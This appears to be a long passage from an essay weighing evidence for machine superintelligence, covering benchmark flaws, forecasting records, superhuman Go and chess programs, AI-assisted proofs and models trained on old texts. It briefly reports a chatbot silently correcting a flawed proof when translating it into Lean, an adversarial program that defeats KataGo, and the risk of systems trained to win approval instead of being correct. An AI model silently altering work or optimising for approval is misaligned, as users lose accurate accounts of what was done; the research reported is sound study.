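Even an accurate score may not measure the ability people think it measures. Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmark results are poor evidence of general intelligence, and their best example is SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models try to fix 500 real faults in open-source software. Companies used it for years to advertise new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it, after an audit of 138 problems that a strong model had often failed. The auditors found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of these problems, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

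Memorised answers make a model look better than it is, but tests that reject correct solutions make it look worse. About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed. If the tests for all of them rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer who hadn't seen the answers would score about 84 per cent.

SWE-bench Pro is a harder version built partly from private code that models could not have seen. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it, while comparable models scored over 70 per cent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith rightly warn that some of this drop reflects longer and harder tasks. They also cite an experiment in which some commercial models could guess a hidden wrong option in multiple-choice questions, which is difficult without having seen the question. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects such contamination in all cases.

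Landgrebe and Smith connect these problems with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. This can raise the published score through luck alone. If twenty equally good versions receive ratings that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best rating will be 19 points too high on average.

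A score can also depend on the software around the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, when it ran in software with features tailored to OpenAI's models. It scored 62.7 per cent in the neutral version of the software.

But contamination can't explain all of the progress. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, doesn't publish the games it uses for scoring. When it released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent, so even the neutral score is a large improvement in half a year. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, but a model still has to work out the rules of each new one. A model also can't have memorised the answer to a mathematical problem that nobody had solved.

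Landgrebe and Smith accept that models keep improving, though by smaller amounts, on tests designed to resist contamination. They still expect tests with constantly renewed, held-out material to show that machines can't cope with what is absent from their training data. The ARC-AGI-3 result counts only somewhat against that prediction, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

### Scores and real work

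Even if benchmarks were flawless, forecasters would still have to infer general ability from test performance, and that step is the least well measured in the chain. Lee also reports separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Astra scores 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Astra's overall score of 166 doesn't show that difference, and it excludes abilities that no benchmark tests.

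In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduces a benchmark of professional work in fields such as chip design, law and biology, on which the best model scores 12 per cent. A low score on a new benchmark is weaker evidence than it looks, because designers usually want tasks that current models fail. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years.

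AI models seem weakest at tasks where success is hard to check. In METR's November tests, models were asked to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that AI does worse on messier tasks.

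Naam estimates the size of the gap from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. By his calculation, their models have an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes on real tasks at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that convert index scores into METR horizons are 33 and 41 times longer. He concludes that the best-known charts are badly misleading about what AI can do at work.

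Part of this gap arises because METR measured tasks by how long they took generally capable programmers who were new to the problem. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers are such experts, so the unexplained gap may be closer to three- or fourfold. Even a gap that size makes METR's hours a poor guide to what a company can delegate.

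Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts. That conclusion depends on the success rate he chose. According to the Russian report on OpenAI's data, in March the company's coding agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours and 13 per cent of those of four to eight hours. By the autumn, the figures were 46 and 35 per cent. If a curve like METR's is fitted to the figures for each date, the 50 per cent horizon rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours. It doubles roughly every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16.

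This calculation is rough because each curve is drawn through only two points and the 80 per cent figures lie well outside the data. But it suggests that AI is quickly getting better at attempting long tasks while only slowly becoming dependable at short ones. Averages also leave out large differences between types of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI warns that staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved.

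### The record of forecasts

Another way to judge these methods is to look at past predictions, and both sides have made bad ones. According to Alexander, Pinker doubted further progress in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, and in 2022 guessed that larger models would still make simple mistakes like GPT-3's, such as miscounting trophies. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI still couldn't infer that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening had been alive in the afternoon, and wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Later models solved such problems easily.

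Pinker's examples were therefore a poor guide to what the next models would be unable to do, and Alexander was right to expect that larger models would overcome the limitations Pinker cited. The remark about exponential improvement is harder to judge, because progress is exponential when measured in METR's hours but linear on Epoch's index. Nothing so far has contradicted Pinker's broader view that machines will always exceed people at some things and not at others.

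Expert panels have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2021, professional forecasters recruited for the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best model to solve about 13 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The best model solved 50 per cent. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute survey, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys a year apart, so neither date deserves much confidence.

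Even people who follow the trends closely have been too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that her forecasts for 2026 felt much too conservative a month after she made them. The trend since 2019 implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and METR reported at least 16 hours by May.

Other forecasts overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonable arguments for expecting a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, the newest model at the time, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than the historical 210 days, but without the jump he had thought possible.

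*AI 2027* also forecast faster progress than occurred, though how much faster depends on the comparison. A commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) observed that the scenario's curve required an 80 per cent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, when GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months late, although METR had by then revised its tasks, which lengthened some models' horizons. On SWE-bench, the scenario required 85 per cent by the end of August 2025, and the best score was about 75. Naam finds that the original scenario overestimates the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100, but he adds that Kokotajlo and colleagues had warned of a significant gap between benchmarks and real work.

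Nearly all of these forecasts were about benchmarks a few years ahead, where trend extrapolation has done fairly well, and better than the judgement of people who doubted the trends. It has no such record for AGI, let alone superintelligence, and predicted dates for AGI don't always move earlier when benchmark scores rise. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for AGI had moved from about 50 years away to about five by 2025. In July 2026 the Metaculus median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, roughly two years later than the 2025 figure implied. The comparison is inexact because the earlier figure covers two questions with different definitions, but the predicted date seems to have moved later during a year in which models kept breaking benchmark records.

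## What happened where machines passed the best humans

Machines have already passed the best humans in some fields, so extrapolation is unnecessary there. Games have the longest record and mathematics the newest. Both give some evidence of how long machines take to cross the human range, how far beyond it they go, and whether they find ideas new to experts.

### Chess and Go

AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of AI progress, has estimated how long programs took to progress through levels of human skill at several tasks. They took about 49 years to get from a beginner's level to beyond the best player at chess, about 38 years at draughts and more than 30 at Go. In one test of recognising objects in photographs, they went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in about three years.

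A crossing time of half a century is evidence against concluding from Yudkowsky's picture, which puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, that machines must pass both at nearly the same time. But how long machines take to cross the human range depends on the speed of progress as well as the width of the range. Chess programs improved gradually, largely because computers got faster, while image classifiers improved abruptly once researchers got deep neural networks to work. So the crossing times for games don't carry over to other abilities.

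IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and programs have kept improving since. The highest official rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, from 2014. Rating lists for programs put Stockfish, one of the strongest, above 3,600. A player who is rated $d$ points below an opponent can expect to score

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a gap of 750 points, $E$ is about 0.013. In a hundred games Carlsen at his peak could expect 1.3 points, which might be two or three draws and no wins. The gap is only approximate, because programs earn their ratings by playing one another and not people.

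The best chess programs may now be approaching a limit. They nearly always draw with one another from the normal starting position, so organisers of computer tournaments make them start from openings that favour one side. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a better program could do little better against them from the normal position.

In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one in 2016. Two years later Tencent's program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, a two-stone head start and still won.

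AlphaGo also played moves that surprised experts. DeepMind estimated that a professional would have chosen its 37th move in the second game against Lee about once in 10,000 times. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) found a broader effect when they examined 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, but it rose after superhuman programs appeared, and players also began to try new moves more often. So the programs had found ideas that were new to experts, and people could learn from them.

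### How AlphaZero taught itself

AlphaGo started from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started from only the rules. It learned chess like this:

1. A neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move, plus an estimate of who will win. At first its parameters are random, so its answers are worthless.
2. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore about 800 continuations, and it spends most of them on moves that look promising so far. Its choice is usually better than the network's immediate answer.
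3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search program's choices, and its estimates closer to the real results.
5. The improved network plays the next games.

Each round, the search starts from better immediate answers and reaches better conclusions, which become the next training target. The game results, which are determined by the rules of chess, keep the process from simply reinforcing its own mistakes.

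AlphaZero overtook the chess engine Stockfish, in its version of the time, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It trained by playing 44 million games against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

This is a very clear example of an extendible method. More training and more search improved play throughout the human range, and progress did not slow at the human level, because no step used human play. But the method needs a perfect simulator of its world and a quick, indisputable way to score every attempt.

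The patterns that Schut and colleagues taught to four grandmasters came from AlphaZero. To check that the patterns were new, the researchers kept only those that described AlphaZero's games much better than human games and that a second network could learn from examples. The grandmasters' improvement is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from ordinary practice.

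### Superhuman programs that amateurs can beat

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The new program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although amateurs beat it easily. Its main strategy is to let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then capture the surrounding ring by enclosing it from outside. A decent amateur would see the danger and rescue the ring, but KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late.

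Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. KataGo had learned mostly by playing itself and had probably met very few of the positions the attack creates, because no strong player would aim for them. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three ways to fix the weakness. All three helped against the old attack, but newly trained attackers beat every repaired program.

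KataGo would still beat any professional who played normally. It is better than the best humans on average, over the kinds of game people usually play, but not against every opponent, even though Go has fixed rules and KataGo has practiced on millions of games. An AI that ran a company or negotiated a treaty would have opponents with strong reasons to look for similar weaknesses.

### How a system can surpass the people it learned from

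Unlike AlphaZero, which learned without human games, language models start from human writing. They can still outperform the people they learn from, most simply by averaging out individual errors. Suppose ten club players face the same chess position. Six find the best move, and the other four each choose a different bad one. A model that chooses each move as often as the players did plays the best move 60 per cent of the time, while one that always picks the most popular move plays it every time.

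Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence*. They trained a model on chess games by players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at a level of about 1,500 when it always chose its most probable move. They saw no such gain when they trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, and they attributed this to a lack of variety in the players' mistakes. As with majority votes among AI systems, averaging can't correct a mistake that most of the players share.

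Search can improve a model's results further. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, it has a 99 per cent chance of finding one in 500 attempts. DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, with and without search. The full program rated 5,185 on DeepMind's own scale, and the network without search rated 3,055.

But someone or something has to recognise the successful attempt. If 100 of 10,000 attempts are right, a checker that accepts all the right answers and 1 per cent of the wrong ones will accept 99 wrong answers, so about half of what it accepts is wrong. If it accepts 10 per cent of the wrong ones, only about 9 per cent of what it accepts is right. Search therefore helps most where checking is nearly perfect, and it can make things worse where a persuasive wrong answer gets through.

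Developers can also use the checker during training, by rewarding a model whenever its answer is right. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way in early 2025, without showing it any worked solutions at this stage. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

This kind of reinforcement learning only works if the model sometimes succeeds. A chess program that plays itself always gets a result to learn from, but a model that never proves a theorem gets no reward. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models that had not yet had this training could solve at least as many problems as the trained ones if they had hundreds of attempts at each. This suggests that the training mostly made models reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally. Later training runs were much larger, and the models' mathematical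 results in 2026 make it hard to believe that the training still does only this.

### Mathematics before September 2026

Mathematics suits these methods because software can check a proof. In the programming language Lean, a user writes out every step of an argument, and a small program called the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow from the axioms. Mathematicians have used Lean to build Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

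The early claims that AI had solved open research problems were weak. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the more than 1,000 problems left by Paul Erdős. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) explains that the model had found overlooked solutions on the internet. Ten days later the company Harmonic reported that its model Aristotle had solved problem 124 in six hours. This proof was valid and new, but Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects the problems, pointed out that it settled the easier of two versions. According to the mathematician Terence Tao, Erdős had left out a condition in two of the three papers where he stated the problem, which made it follow from a known theorem.

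Announcements like these cover only successes, so a trial that also counts failures is more informative. In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that they had run a Gemini-based system on all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open. Experts graded 200 of the proposed solutions. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the correct ones answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of those 13 problems already had published solutions. That left five apparently new results from 700 problems, and the researchers suspected that the solved problems had stayed open because few people had tried them.

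FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected and slightly smaller set, then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. In 2021, a version of GPT-3 trained to solve primary-school word problems answered about a third of a test set correctly. Machines therefore took about five years to cover much of the human range of ability at solving set mathematical problems.

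### A machine-made proof about fluids

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether a fluid's smooth flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The official problem allows such a force.

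The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. They finished 88 hours after the effort began, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. If all 10,000 had run throughout, they would have worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about 440 working years. Staff helped by assigning different versions of the problem to different groups and sharing the most useful insights between them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

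The Lean proof turned out to differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example of how this can happen in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave a chatbot an incorrect proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative for $x \ge -1$. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which gives −1 instead of 1 at $x = 0$. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot silently used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but Lean's acceptance is not evidence that the user's written proof was correct.

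In OpenAI's case, Bastounis and colleagues found that one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five, and that another estimate has a different form and proof in Lean. They do not claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

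### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Those points determine how far the prime numbers can stray from their average spacing. Alpöge published a short note and 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper.

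A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library, certified the proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they checked four things:

- Experts in number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same output.
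- Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement. This rules out a proof of something easier with the same name.
- Several proof checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers have themselves been formally proven never to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. An error would now have to get past all of these programs, so the result is far more secure than most published mathematics, which a few referees have read once. Alexandr Wang posted about superintelligence a day after the certification, but Common Dreams still called the proof unverified when it reported on his post.

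The certified result goes beyond Riemann's original function. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed a generalised version for a family called Dirichlet L-functions. Conjectures about wider families remain open. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

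Other claims have had much less scrutiny. This was their status in early December 2026, as far as published reports show:

| Claim | Checks so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | Lean accepts a proof, and mathematicians believe the result | A written proof that matches the Lean code |
| 722 manuscripts on many problems (OpenAI, October) | Many have Lean proofs | Checks on the rest, which OpenAI warns may contain errors |
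| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI, October) | OpenAI released both for experts to examine | A reported outside verdict |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI, October) | Five outside physicists accepted the Lean statement and proof | The 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI has not published |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it | An explanation that people can follow, and a prize decision |
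| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster, November) | None reported from outside the team | A numerical certificate on which the proof depends |

### Whether people would have found these proofs anyway

A correct proof can come from speed or from insight, and the two support different forecasts. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result seems to have come mostly from speed and scale. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already worked out a strategy for layering infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. They lacked a way to keep the outside force smooth across all the layers combined, and the AI systems apparently supplied that step. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had expected this Millennium problem to be solved next. OpenAI began working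 on it only after hearing a rumour that others had succeeded.

The Yang–Mills proof has a similar history. It concerns whether the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces form a mathematically sound theory. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* traces the proof to techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He guesses that the second half of the prize problem, which has no comparable groundwork, is still "pretty far off".

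Ten Balabans in a data centre would still be remarkable. They would fit Bostrom's concept of collective superintelligence much better than his concept of quality superintelligence, because the ideas came from one human and the machines did the labour.

The Riemann hypothesis is the harder case. Tao said in March that mathematicians value such problems because a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics, or a link between areas that nobody had connected (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). In August Anthropic said that it didn't expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found even that a colossal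 shock, and calls the full result "several orders of magnitude more shocking" (Hindustan Times, *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*).

However, surprise is a poor measure of originality, because a known technique can work unexpectedly well. Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. One contribution he credits to Claude involves theta lifts, a known way of turning certain highly symmetrical functions into others. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that Claude proposed how long a chain of these lifts should be. That sounds like a bold use of existing tools, and a new connection between areas might be no more than that. But it is one detail from a very long argument, and Alpöge admits he hasn't mastered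 all the mathematics in it.

A human may also have been close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete draft proof on the same day, after nearly 12 years of work without AI. His former supervisor Brian Conrad considers it credible, but Masullo says the 940-page manuscript has many problems and is far from ready. If he can repair it, he will have shown that one person could also prove the hypothesis without AI.

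The Lean and Mathlib communities refer to "new ideas" in Alpöge's proof, but so far nobody can say in detail what they are. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, notes in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft guide to it. What the ideas are matters for the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that systems trained on human writing can only recombine human concepts. If specialists find a concept in the proof that no mathematician had, and that Alpöge didn't supply, it will be the best evidence yet against the barrier. If they find only known tools in a chain too long for people to handle, the barrier could survive, but it would matter less than many had thought.

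Choosing what to prove is another part of a mathematician's work, and people did that in all the major cases. Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper "doesn't teach us much" in its present form. This is a real shortcoming, but not necessarily a permanent one, because models are also getting better at explaining proofs.

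### Work that no program can check

There is much less evidence where success depends on judgement, and the results are less impressive. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

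Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have answered a question themselves may not judge another answer impartially. Stronger models have also appeared since July. Still, the pattern matches METR's experience in November, when its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In both cases, the agents could do research tasks that a computer can test, such as making code run, but did poorly at deciding what was worth doing or what the results meant.

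Laboratory work adds another obstacle, because somebody has to handle the materials. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organisation, ran an eight-week randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They attempted a series of biological tasks, either with the internet alone or with AI models as well. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, against 6.6 per cent of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences were not statistically significant either.

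This trial is no longer reliable evidence that AI is of little use in a laboratory, though people often cite it that way. It tested models from mid-2025, when the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was still about 5 per cent. It also measured how much AI helps beginners, not whether AI can outdo an expert. No comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared, so nobody knows whether AI has improved at biology by anything like as much as it has at mathematics.

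### From proofs to everything else

In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky argues that the Riemann proof matters well beyond mathematics because the methods behind it should generalise to making AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He adds that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign, whereas earlier successes could have been famous problems that happened to suit machines.

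The second point is strong because companies choose which successes to announce, and a target named decades ago avoids much of that problem. The first is also plausible, at least for tasks where a test is quick and cheap. AI research only partly fits that description. A program can time a faster algorithm in minutes, but learning whether a new training method works at full scale can take months and cost a great deal. There is no agreed test for whether a model has become wiser or more trustworthy.

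General superiority would also require AI to surpass people at tasks whose results people can't test. Skills learned on testable tasks might carry over. Someone who has learned to spot a gap in a proof may also be better at spotting one in a business plan, and the common factor in benchmark scores suggests that models' abilities tend to rise together. AI's lead over champion debaters also shows that machines can pass experts without a checker as strict as Lean, though that lead came mostly from speed. But the mathematical breakthroughs and the rejected research papers came within a few months of each other. If mathematical skill had carried over fully, the gap in quality between them should have been much smaller, even allowing for the stronger models behind the breakthroughs.

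Developers could also invent better tests for fields that lack them. They might reward a model for predicting the results of experiments, or train it on the verdicts of expert panels. But experiments are slow, and panels can approve wrong answers that are persuasive, so training on their verdicts could produce a system that is superhuman at winning approval rather than at finding correct answers.

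So the record is good reason to expect machines to go well beyond the best humans at tasks where results can be checked easily and reliably, provided that the methods can make initial progress and people were not already near the limit of what is possible. It is also strong evidence that training on human work does not confine a system to the human level. The record is a reason to take seriously the possibility that machines will also surpass the best humans in medicine, management or politics, but nobody has yet shown that the same methods work without such a check.

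## What evidence would separate a forecast from a speculation

A result can help to settle the dispute about superintelligence only if the two sides expected different things. Here, believers are people who think that present methods will carry machines far past the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Sceptics think that machines will excel where answers are easy to check and keep trailing people at much of the rest. Someone undecided between them can work out what to think after a result $E$ from

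$$\frac{P(B \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid B)}{P(E \mid S)}$$

where $B$ means that the believers are right and $S$ that the sceptics are. The last fraction compares how likely the result was on each view.

Suppose believers rated a result 90 per cent likely and sceptics rated it 80 per cent likely. If the result occurred, someone who had given the two views even odds would now put them at 0.9 to 0.8, and their belief in the believers' view would rise only from 50 to about 53 per cent. If the ratings had been 50 and 5 per cent, the odds would become ten to one and that belief would rise to about 91 per cent.

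Another saturated benchmark is a result of the first kind, because nearly everyone now expects models to reach the top of most tests within a few years. It would take twenty such results to move belief as far as one result of the second kind, and only if they were independent, which benchmark scores are not. A benchmark that models failed to saturate would be more informative and, on the same ratings, would lower belief to 33 per cent.

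### Asking an old model for a new theory

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If yes, it's AGI," he said, according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark*. Elon Musk reportedly objected that passing would show superintelligence instead, because Einstein was so exceptional (NewsNowGr's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*).

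Zahavy argues that language models can't make this kind of leap, so he should expect failure. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains his reasoning. Models learn by reducing errors, and Newton's theory had almost none. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had blamed it on an unseen planet called Vulcan, and Zahavy thinks a program would have done the same. Einstein instead imagined someone in free fall, who would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration can't be told apart from the inside.

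That argument omits a contradiction Einstein also knew about. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly, but special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light. A program rewarded for finding contradictions between theories could have worked on this one, even without errors in the data.

Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. A 1911 training cutoff is therefore a poor choice, because Einstein published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in 1907, and the training data could include the leap that Zahavy thinks a model couldn't make. A cutoff at the end of 1906 would separate the two views better, though people who believe a model could succeed would also have to give success a lower probability.

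Several groups have now trained models on old texts alone. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931. Levine and colleagues repeat Hassabis's question but don't report trying to answer it. In their closest experiment, they showed talkie a few programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, and it produced the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

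*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions an attempt at Hassabis's own test, called Machina Mirabilis. GPT-1905, which has 3.29 billion parameters, is smaller than talkie. Its training text covered Lorentz's work on electrons but not special relativity. As far as published reports show, no model of this kind has produced a theory of relativity.

These failures are very weak evidence. By the usual rule of thumb, training talkie took about $2 \times 10^{22}$ calculations, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Levine and colleagues think they can gather well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If believers gave such a model a 1 per cent chance of finding general relativity and sceptics gave it 0.1 per cent, its failure would lower the belief of someone who was at 50 per cent to 49.8 per cent.

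If talkie succeeded, leaked information might explain the result. Its training texts are supposed to end in 1930, but it can reproduce facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War. Later text can enter the training data through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. Levine and colleagues also used two recent Claude models to train talkie to hold a conversation, and a smaller version wrote in listicles after this training.

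Leaks are hard to rule out from a model's behaviour. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests a model on 2,344 dated events, measuring its surprisal (how improbable it rates each event) and whether it can recall them. But a modern history book in the training data would also improve the model's answers about earlier events. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that the surprisal of a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff rose gradually, starting before 1840, with no sudden jump that could confirm the date. This happened partly because historians did not compile the chronicles of the last two decades before the cutoff until later. A single leaked article about Einstein could invalidate the test without showing up in averages like these.

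Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1906 doesn't solve the problem. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) finds that such prompting produces unconvincing results. Changing the names is not enough either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model pairs of rival explanations, three of them from real scientific episodes, and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. The model was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names, but only 48 per cent, no better than guessing, with disguised ones. Relativity, the favourite target for this test, is one of the hardest to disguise, and the model still got it right every time because $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ is recognisable even with renamed variables.

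*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes another way to withhold an answer, which is to make a modern model forget a result and everything that leads to it, then ask the model to derive the result again. This would allow much larger models than old books can support, but it works only if the model forgets completely. *InquiTree* (2026) instead compares agents on papers from before and after their training cutoffs and finds that they do worse on the later ones. But it used only 30 papers, and some of the cutoff dates are estimates.

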